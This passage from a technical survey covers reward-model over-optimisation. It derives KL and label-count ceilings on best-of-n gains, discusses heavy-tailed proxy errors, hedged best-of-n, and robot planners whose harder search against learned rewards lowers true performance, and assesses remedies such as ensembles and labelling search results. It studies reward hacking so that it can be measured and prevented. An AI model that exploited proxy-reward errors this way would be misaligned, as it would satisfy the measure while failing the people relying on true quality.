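The formula combines two limits, one from KL divergence and one from the labels. For the KL limit, note that the starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the reward it gets is an ordinary normal draw. The average of e^(t(R − μ)) is then at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions: the average of any quantity f under the new one is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. With f = t(R − μ), this gives

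tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t leaves K/t + tσ²/2 on the right. That expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain therefore grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, which agrees with the early part of the 2022 curves.

For the label limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of the others earns μ on average. The gain thus cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the highest value of R − μ among the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, or zero if they are all below average. Now e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those responses. On average there are at most 2pM of them, and each adds e^(t²σ²/2) on average. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(tΔ) is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms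 gives

tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same minimisation gives an upper bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both upper bounds hold, so the smaller one applies.

If p = 1 and the KL limit is too loose to matter, the ceiling is about 4.17σ with 3,000 comparisons and about 5.16σ with 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises it by 24%. Doubling the 3,000-comparison ceiling would take around 650 trillion comparisons. If p = 0.01 instead, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 45%, from 2.87σ to 4.17σ, so extra labels raise the ceiling more when each one gives little information about other prompts.

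The two limits meet where K = log(1 + 2pM). With p = 1, that is 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the KL budget with log(pM). The theorem bounds the best possible policy, and real policies can do much worse, so it does not predict a fall in true reward beyond the point where the limits meet.

The researchers also show that M comparisons can get within a constant factor of the ceiling if they are used to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses completely, and the best of them is on average about 3.2σ above the mean. Noisy labels do not change the ceiling, and the method still works if each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it won.

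### Why search-directed labels fall outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the rewards. The half of the proof about labels depends on this, because it treats each compared response as an ordinary draw with mean reward μ. Responses found by search with a useful scorer have an average reward above μ.

As an extreme case, suppose a perfect scorer searches a billion responses and sends the best two to an annotator. With M = 1 and p = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.48σ, but both responses are around 6σ above the mean, so a policy that picked either would far exceed the ceiling. Nearly all the information would have come from the scorer rather than the annotator's single label.

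Choosing each pair based on earlier answers also breaks the assumption, even without a scorer. In a knockout tournament with noiseless labels, 300,000 comparisons find the best of 300,001 responses, which averages about 4.6σ above the mean. That is well above the 3.2σ from ranking 774 responses but below the 5.16σ ceiling. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work, so their law describes plainly sampled labels and does not cover search.

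### The experiment

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired them off to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They made smaller datasets by using fewer prompts, still with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore varied the range of prompts together with the number of labels. Adding more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

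The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, the researchers tried best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward, which is the peak of the over-optimisation curve. They then fitted a + b·√(log M) to ten proxies of the same size, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the √(log M) curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation between the ten peaks (R² = 0.992). A curve in log M had an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The √(log M) and log M curves are hard to tell apart because log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, where its square root is nearly a straight line. The researchers' statistical tests did not distinguish between them for this proxy, but favoured √(log M) for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels.

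Noise again made it harder to tell which curve fitted better. When the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, a third of them changed, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-n). When they replaced best-of-n with exponential weighting of the responses, which imitates an ideal KL-penalised policy, the tests did not distinguish the two curves for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels. Returns diminish steeply under both curves, so the choice between them makes only a modest practical difference. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons adds as much as going from 3,000 to 300,000 did if log M is right, and 83% as much if √(log M) is right.

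The experiment fitted a and b freely, so it tested the shape of the law but not the height of the ceiling. Best-of-8,192 sampling shifts the output distribution by 8.0 nats, which caps the gain at 4.0σ however many labels are used. If p were 1, the label limit would pass that cap at about 1,500 comparisons, but the measured peaks followed the fitted curve up to 300,000. Either p was far below 1 or the trained proxies fell well short of the ceiling.

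The gold scores were not exactly normal either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This skew is less worrying than the opposite would be, because the proof requires only that very high rewards be no more common than in a normal distribution. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the bulk of a different reward model's scores was also often skewed, but that the upper tail was close to that of a truncated normal distribution.

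### Heavy-tailed errors

Both halves of the MIT proof assume that the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is finite. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this average is infinite for every positive t because very large values are not rare enough. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption about true rewards, whereas the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on policies that gain proxy reward at almost no KL divergence concerns the proxy's errors.

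Suppose such a policy assigns a total probability of 1/t to outputs whose error is above some threshold t. This adds about one point or more to its average proxy reward. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare those outputs were originally.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL cost if the old share was 1/t³ | KL cost if the old share was e^(−t) | KL cost if errors are standard normal |
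|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats | 500 nats |

Only the 1/t³ tail is heavy. At t = 1,000, training has made the extreme outputs a million times more likely, so the log probability ratio for each is log 10⁶, or 13.8 nats. KL divergence averages this ratio over all outputs, and only one output in a thousand is extreme, so the extreme outputs add only about 0.014 nats. The other 999 are of the same quality as before. A KL penalty fails here because the change that raises the reward barely increases the penalty.

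Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, so true quality could rise too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence, where making rare errors more extreme may raise the proxy reward more efficiently than improving ordinary answers. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but it would also ignore real extremes. For example, if a trading program's rewards are clipped, all losses beyond the limit are penalised equally, however large they are.

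Best-of-n cannot exploit heavy tails with so little KL divergence, because it makes any given output at most n times more likely. A millionfold increase requires an n of at least a million, which gives a KL divergence of about 12.8 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

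That limits the proxy reward without protecting true quality. Kwa and colleagues also studied threshold selection, where a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds some level. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true quality back to where it started. The result can be worse when errors depend on quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that, on questions with checkable answers, best-of-n eventually picks only wrong answers if their scores have a heavier tail, even if right answers usually score higher. The wider spread described earlier has the same effect.

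### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy that starts from random strings is hardly realistic. The researchers also ran an optimiser that searches for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string it found 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas the theorem describes a policy that gains a large reward while moving very little.

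The evidence is limited because the optimiser covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard tail model nor checked whether such a fit would be stable. A reward model can also look light-tailed on ordinary text but behave differently under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy to find token strings, including nonsense, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed an inflated upper tail. The target model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of a few outputs more heavily, made the separate model's score level off instead of falling. This also helped when the researchers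 created heavy tails artificially by raising proxy scores to the sixth power or higher.

If reward models' errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in true quality that OpenAI measured in 2022 needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think it is dependence between error and quality. One of their examples has normally distributed quality and an error that averages zero at every level of quality, but with a standard deviation of 2 for middling outputs (quality between −1 and 1) and no error at all for the rest. The highest proxy scores then come from middling outputs with lucky errors, because an error of a given size is more common than a true quality of that size. As the threshold for selection rises, average true quality climbs to about 0.7, falls to about 0.3 and then slowly approaches 1, although every tail is light. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the lucky outputs come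 increasingly from the top of the middling range.)

Dependence between quality and error does not by itself guarantee harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the case where the two are jointly normal, with any correlation. If quality has a larger variance than error, it keeps rising as the proxy rises. But jointly normal variables have a linear relation, so quality in this model cannot rise and then fall. That pattern requires a proxy that is informative for ordinary outputs but misleading for the highest-scoring ones, and measuring tails does not show whether a reward model has this property.

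### Hedged best-of-n

A developer who suspects that the proxy overrates its top-ranked outputs can select less strictly by using soft best-of-n. This method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the output's proxy score. When λ = 0, all n outputs are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this hedging and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the right strength. HedgeTune uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which a little more optimisation stops helping. In one of the paper's examples, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the fraction of plain samples that an output beats on proxy reward. Quality is therefore highest near the 92nd percentile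 of the proxy's ranking and falls to zero at the very top. If the best output has quality 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues justify the search for a single best setting with a theorem that true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. For example, suppose true reward is u³ − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where u is a response's percentile under the proxy, scaled from 0 to 1. The expected true reward under best-of-n reaches 0.71 at n = 17, falls to 0.18 near n = 1,000 and then climbs towards 1. The theorem's conclusion holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

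Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger gold model. Where true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat as n grew. The rise and fall was more apparent for proxies trained on less data. This resembles the MIT result, but some of the proxies trained on more data made true reward fall from the start, whereas the MIT law predicts a higher peak. Khalaf and colleagues tentatively suggest that a larger dataset may make a proxy's errors appear earlier. Their proxies were also less than a tenth the size of the smallest MIT one, and may have been too small to use the extra labels. In a few runs, true reward stayed flat or fell at first and then rose at large n, so a developer who stopped early would have missed the improvement.

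One fixed strength may not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how densely the sampled scores cluster near their maximum, and chooses more cautiously on prompts where they cluster most. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples, this avoided the late decline of best-of-n and was more accurate than a rule that was cautious on every prompt. The estimate becomes unreliable below about 50 samples, and it uses only proxy scores, so it cannot detect that the proxy is wrong.

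HedgeTune can detect this, but only if its calibration sample includes outputs ranked as highly as those best-of-n tends to select. The output best-of-1,000 selects comes from the top 0.1% of the proxy's ranking 63% of the time, but a calibration sample of 1,000 unselected outputs contains, on average, one output from that range.

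## Robot planners that search against a learned reward

A robot that plans its movements searches again at every step, because each action changes what it can do next. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how this search affects performance when the planner scores its plans with a reward model learned from preferences. On four of their five main tasks, harder search made the robot perform worse, although the reward models agreed with 75–97% of held-out labels. They also directly tested whether labelling the results of search reduces over-optimisation, by using half of a fixed labelling budget on the planner's own behaviour.

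### How the planner works

The planner uses a standard method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to copy recorded behaviour. At every step, the following happens:

1. The cloned policy plans the next 20 actions from the robot's current state.
2. The planner makes 256 versions of this plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. A simulator works out where each version leads. The reward model scores every step, and the planner adds up the scores.
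4. The planner averages the 256 versions, weighting each in proportion to e^(score/λ).
5. The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and the process starts again from the new state.

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. At λ = 3, a plan that scores one point above another gets 1.4 times its weight. At λ = 0.01, it gets e^100 times the weight, so the action comes almost entirely from the top-scoring plan. At very low temperatures, the method is best-of-256 applied to plans. The weights also solve the KL-penalised problem from RLHF, with λ as the penalty strength and equal weights as the starting policy.

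Bakshi and Bose let the planner use the same simulator that ran the robot, so wrong predictions about movement cannot explain the planner's failures. The reward models were small networks trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Crowdworkers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of two simulated walkers, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For a simulated arm, a program compared clips by their true reward with some added noise, and agreed with the true ranking 86–88% of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs of arm clips themselves. They saw the clips side by side in random order and could answer "can't tell".

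### What harder search did

The figures below are true returns (the total true reward over an episode), averaged over 10 or 20 runs. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01.

| | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 | 898 | 1,111 | 412 | 502 |
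| Equal weights (no search) | 852 | 852 | 1,051 | 233 | 418 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 707 | 851 | 950 | 480 | 468 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 | 262 | 356 |
| True reward, hard search | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 | 980 | 396 |

With 500 synthetic labels, hard search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs, while the planner with equal weights opened it every time. With the true reward, the same hard search did better than the cloned policy. The failures to open the drawer therefore come from the learned reward, not the search procedure.

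The worst result came from one researcher's 300 labels. With gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but it failed in all 20 at every temperature of 0.1 or below. Using 500 labels from both researchers did not help. But human labels did better than synthetic ones on the plate-slide task, where 300 human labels gave a return of 1,066 under hard search, compared with 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs.

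On the hopper, returns fell from 575 to 396 under harder search even when the planner used the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and at temperatures of 1 or below the hopper fell over before the end of most episodes. Some of the loss with the learned reward may therefore not come from errors in that reward. Search helped on a fifth task, opening a window, where returns rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, whatever the number of labels.

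With more labels, harder search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task, but it still did on plate-slide. With 2,000 synthetic labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate-slide return from 977 to 319.

Within each task, the true return roughly followed a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Gao and colleagues had found the same shape for best-of-n with language models. The return peaked near d = 1.2 for the cheetah and near d = 1.0 for the hopper. These are small amounts of search, since spreading all the weight evenly over 61 of the 256 plans already gives d = 1.2, and picking a single plan gives d = 2.4.

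The effect also appeared in variants of the set-up. When the planner predicted movement with a learned model instead of the simulator, harder search still lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650. With a reward model that scored camera images, the planner opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs under hard search. Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-n on single actions, using a scorer trained on 500 comparisons. On both the drawer and plate-slide, the chosen action did worse than a random candidate when n was 16 or more, but with a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons it did better at every n.

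All of these experiments used small networks in simulation. Most results average only 10 runs (five training seeds, each with two starting positions), and the researchers were the only human labellers on the arm tasks. The fall from 707 to 504 is about 2.4 times its standard error, so its size is uncertain. The fall from 851 to 216 with human labels is far too large to be noise between runs, but it comes from a single set of labels.

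### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on 300 human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the experiment, 0.97. The one trained on 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 0.88. But across the 256 plans the planner was choosing among, that model's scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

The held-out pairs came from the same recordings as the training pairs. In the arm recordings, action noise ranged from none to a lot, so many pairs differed greatly in quality. The planner's 256 candidates are all variations on one plan, so ranking them is a different task. On the hopper, by contrast, the reward model did better on the planner's candidates than on the recorded data. Its scores for single steps correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward on the recorded data, but its scores for the candidates correlated at 0.66 with their true returns.

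The correlation on the candidates determines what gentle search gains. Suppose the planner weights plans in proportion to e^(η × score) for a small η. The average true return then rises by about η times the covariance of score and true return, while the KL divergence is about η²/2 times the variance of the scores. Eliminating η gives

gain ≈ √2 · ρ · σ_J · d,

where ρ is the correlation and σ_J is the standard deviation of the true returns. Held-out accuracy does not appear in the formula, which matched the measured slope to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. With ρ = 0.07, search at d = 1 gains about 0.1 standard deviations. Adding noise to the cloned plan had already cost 0.7–2.2 standard deviations in most settings, so selection came nowhere near making up for it. On the window task, the noise cost only 0.33 standard deviations and selection won back 0.7–1.0, which is why search helped there.

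The failure with human labels also depended on pairs that the person could not tell apart. The labeller agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided, but called 55 of the 300 ties. Bakshi and Bose retrained the reward model on different versions of the same data:

| Training data | Runs in which hard search opened the drawer |
|---|---|
| All 300 pairs, in their true order | 6 of 10 |
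| 55 random pairs removed | 6 of 10 |
| The 55 tied pairs removed, the rest in their true order | 0 of 10 |

Correcting the labeller's few mistakes on the other pairs was therefore not enough, because the labels still didn't show which option was better in each close pair. A planner needs that information to choose among similar plans. Under hard search, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Held-out accuracy could hardly reveal this problem, since a tie has no right answer to score against. The held-out set was also very small, with only 30 of the 300 pairs.

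Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar blind spot when they trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer.

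Before training, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. This average was high because 83% of the failures were ordinary ones, such as not opening any drawer, and successes outscored those about 91% of the time. Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures, the one kind that training would make more common, only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Instead of relying on the average, Luo and colleagues recommend using runs of the untrained policy to check whether any kind of failure scores well above the other outcomes it could replace. On a separate block-stacking task, this check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong.

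Language models show the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and size that differed only in their random seeds. The models had almost identical held-out accuracy, but once a policy had been optimised against one of them, the others often scored the policy's outputs differently. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would produce the better policy.

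### A bound on the error in the expected gain

Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound on how much errors in the reward model can distort a planner's estimate of the gain from search. Suppose there are N plans. Plan i has a true return J_i and a learned score Ĵ_i, so the reward model's error is e_i = Ĵ_i − J_i. Without search, every plan has weight 1/N. Search multiplies plan i's weight by a factor w_i, and these factors average 1.

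The true gain from search, Δ, is the average of (w_i − 1)J_i over the N plans. The gain that the reward model predicts, Δ̂, is the average of (w_i − 1)Ĵ_i. The chi-squared divergence measures how far search has moved the weights:

χ² = the average of (w_i − 1)².

It is 0 without search and N − 1 when one plan gets all the weight. If σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, then

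|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ σ_e · √χ².

The proof starts from the difference between the two gains, which is the average of (w_i − 1)e_i. Because the factors w_i average 1, subtracting the mean error from every e_i does not change this average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound, since the root-mean-square values of w_i − 1 and the centred errors are √χ² and σ_e. The two sides are equal when the reward model overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so no smaller bound is possible if the developer knows only σ_e.

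If the learned reward has the same error for every plan, that error does not affect which plan the planner chooses. Only differences in error between the candidate plans matter, and testing the reward model on other data does not measure those differences.

### When not to search

The same inequality limits the predicted gain. Let σ_Ĵ be the standard deviation of the learned scores. Replacing the errors with the scores in the proof shows that Δ̂ is at most σ_Ĵ · √χ². The true gain that a planner can guarantee is the predicted gain minus the largest possible error, so

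guaranteed gain = Δ̂ − σ_e√χ² ≤ (σ_Ĵ − σ_e)√χ².

If the errors vary across the plans at least as much as the scores do, the right-hand side is never positive. No amount of search can then guarantee an improvement, and the planner should keep the weights equal.

If the errors vary less than the scores, some search is always worthwhile in this worst-case sense. The weights w_i = 1 + (Ĵ_i − mean score)/λ, with λ large enough that none is negative, give a predicted gain of σ_Ĵ²/λ and a √χ² of σ_Ĵ/λ. The guaranteed gain is therefore (σ_Ĵ − σ_e)√χ², which is positive.

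The best weights have nearly the same form:

w_i = max(0, (Ĵ_i − c)/λ), with λ√χ² = σ_e,

where c makes the factors average 1. Raising w_i slightly changes the guaranteed gain in proportion to Ĵ_i − σ_e(w_i − 1)/√χ². At the best weights this quantity is the same for every plan still in use, since otherwise moving weight from one plan to another would help. The weights therefore rise in a straight line with the score, with slope √χ²/σ_e, and any that would be negative become zero.

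Picking the single best plan out of 256 is much riskier. It makes √χ² about 16, while the top score is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean if scores are normally distributed. This guarantees a gain only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than 18% of that of the scores. The condition gets stricter as the number of plans, N, increases, because √χ² grows like √N while the top score grows only like √(log N).

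Preference labels don't fix the scale of the scores, so a developer needs a scale-independent version of the rule. Rescaling the true returns to best fit the scores gives σ_e = σ_Ĵ√(1 − ρ²), where σ_e and σ_Ĵ are the standard deviations of the errors and the scores, and ρ is the correlation between scores and true returns across the planner's candidates. A gain is then guaranteed exactly when ρ is positive. With ρ = 0.07, the errors vary 99.8% as much as the scores, so the rule still permits search but guarantees almost no gain.

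Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true size of the errors. It lost at none of them and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the setting. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. The guarantee covers only the choice among plans over the next 20 steps. On plate-slide, those choices helped on average, and the loss came from consequences beyond the 20 steps.

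### Earlier work on chi-squared divergence

The mathematics builds on two papers about language models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that a KL penalty is too weak and that chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the starting policy to a new one. The policy from Kwa and colleagues' theorem that made extreme outputs a million times more likely has a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

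Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the idea to choosing among sampled answers. They proved that the possible loss from reward errors under best-of-n grows with √n, and that the loss reaches this order in some cases. Chi-squared divergence helps explain this growth. The density n·u^(n−1) gives best-of-n a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 499. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples answers using the same clipped straight-line weights as above. With a fixed penalty, its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

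The earlier bound used the average squared error, so it stayed above zero even when the policy had not changed. Bakshi and Bose instead used the spread of the error around its mean, so the bound is zero when there is no search. They also turned the bound into a stopping rule that a planner can check from its own weights.

### Calibration and other remedies

In practice, a developer doesn't know how large the reward model's errors are on the planner's candidates. Bakshi and Bose estimate this from 100 pairs of candidates that a judge has ranked. If the reward model orders a share c of the pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is sin(π(c − ½)), assuming normal distributions. A share of 50% gives a correlation of 0, and 75% gives 0.71. The planner then sets its temperature by the rule above, or doesn't search if the estimate is zero or negative.

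The table compares this with other remedies. All except the calibrated and automatic temperatures use λ = 0.01.

| | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate-slide | Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 504 | 216 | 436 | 262 | 356 |
| Chi-squared weights | 480 | 211 | 448 | 364 | 303 |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 | 295 | 374 |
| Chi-squared weights, ensemble mean | 538 | 219 | 360 | 485 | 448 |
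| Automatic temperature | 650 | 262 | 662 | 521 | 569 |
| Calibrated temperature | 840 | 852 | 959 | 357 | 539 |
| Cloned policy alone | 898 | 898 | 1,111 | 412 | 502 |

Chi-squared weights alone did little. They gave similar true returns to exponential weights when both were equally far from uniform, so they help mainly by staying closer to uniform at a given temperature. The calibrated temperature was the safest choice on the arm, where every run succeeded, but largely because the planner searched less. With human labels, it did not search at all. On both arm tasks in the table, running the cloned policy still worked better than any of these remedies. On the window task, where search helps, the calibrated planner lost some of the gain by searching conservatively.

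The calibrated results in the table also depend on a judge who knows the true returns. When the researcher whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. Rankings can't expose a reward model's mistakes if the judge makes the same ones. Both researchers also called about 70% of the pairs ties, so only the easier pairs counted. After a correction for the ties, the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings too.

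The cautious ensemble in the table averages the scores of five reward models and subtracts their standard deviation, so it penalises plans on which the models disagree. The idea came from work on language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They tried two ways of combining the scores: taking the lowest, and subtracting the variance from the mean. With either method, they saw no over-optimisation under best-of-n up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

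Eisenstein and colleagues found a more limited benefit with human preference data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when their members were pretrained with different random seeds. But the members still shared some errors, and policies learned to exploit those errors. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long.

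Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* why disagreement between models can't reveal the errors they share. Suppose J models have errors of equal variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average error is σ²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J), while their expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is σ²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J. With five models and r = 0.8, averaging removes only 16% of the error variance, and estimating the error from the disagreement gives less than half its real size. A shared error and a real difference in quality produce identical scores, so measuring the shared part requires checking against an outside source.

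This fits the planner's results, where disagreement underestimated the error by a factor of up to 2.8. In the simple model above, that would require a correlation of about 0.86. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, hard search took the arm into a corner the recordings had never covered. The five models disagreed there, and the cautious ensemble opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With human labels, the models mostly made the same mistake, and the ensemble opened the drawer only once.

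### Labelling the planner's own trajectories

If the reward model fails where it has no labels, a developer can collect labels there. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 pairs of recorded clips from the drawer task and let the planner search against it. They then labelled 250 pairs of clips from the resulting episodes and trained a new reward model on all 500 pairs. The table gives the true return and the number of successful runs under hard search.

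| Source of the 500 labels | Single reward model | Cautious ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clips only | 504 (11 of 20) | 801 (10 of 10) |
| Half recorded clips, half planner's episodes | 834 (8 of 10) | 975 (10 of 10) |

With the total number of labels fixed, using half of them on the planner's behaviour added 330 points for a single model and 174 for the ensemble. The ensemble trained this way beat the cloned policy's 898 and roughly matched a single model trained on 2,000 recorded pairs, which scored 948. This was the most effective remedy Bakshi and Bose tried on the drawer.

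Here, search only selected the clips to label. An independent judge supplied the labels, so the result depends on the judge's quality. The comparison used synthetic labels, which follow the true reward apart from some noise, whereas a person might find many of the planner's clips too similar to rank.

The test also covers only one round of labelling on one task. The success counts for the single model, 8 of 10 and 11 of 20, could easily differ by chance, so the returns are the main evidence. The test does not show that the new clips had to come from search, since 250 clips of other unfamiliar behaviour might have helped too.

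An earlier experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to bring three masses joined by springs to rest. They began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more, each comparing the current learned controller with another one. The resulting controller performed about as well as one trained on 300 pairs, and a fixed rule standing in for a human judge preferred it from 98 of 200 starting positions. But the researchers did just as well by choosing 20 pairs from existing recordings, favouring pairs that were varied and hard for the model to predict. That controller was preferred from 101 of the 200 positions. The system was small and linear, and in each round the researchers kept the better-performing of two trained versions, which used information beyond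 the 40 labels.

Searching for overrated behaviour can even be useful while labelling continues. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that adds bonuses for uncertainty, whereas a cautious ensemble penalises it. A simulated judge with access to the true reward compares clips of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons. On a drawer-opening task, success averaged 77.7% over training, compared with 43.7% for a version without the bonuses. Both versions collected labels on their own planner's behaviour, so the difference shows the benefit of seeking uncertainty, not of labelling search results.

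Bakshi and Bose tried a similar optimistic planner against a reward model that received no new labels. The planner scored 68 on plate-slide and never succeeded, and removing the optimism did not fix this. In Nabail and colleagues' system, an overrated movement can appear in the next batch of comparisons, where the judge can mark it down. Once the labelling budget runs out, their robot switches from planning to following a learned policy.

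## Choosing which outputs experts label

Labelling a planner's own behaviour helped to correct a robot's reward model. A language-model developer has a similar decision to make when expert time is scarce. If physicians can review only a handful of clinical notes, the developer might use their verdicts to correct a cheap LLM judge, and then optimise the policy against the corrected judge. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, asked which outputs the experts should see. They compared three sources:

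- Plain samples come from the starting policy.
- Optimised samples come from a policy that has already been optimised against the uncorrected judge.
- Envelope samples are optimised samples reweighted towards outputs that the optimised policy still rarely produces.

Here optimisation takes the place of the planner's search as the way to find outputs that the judge overrates.

### A bound on the damage

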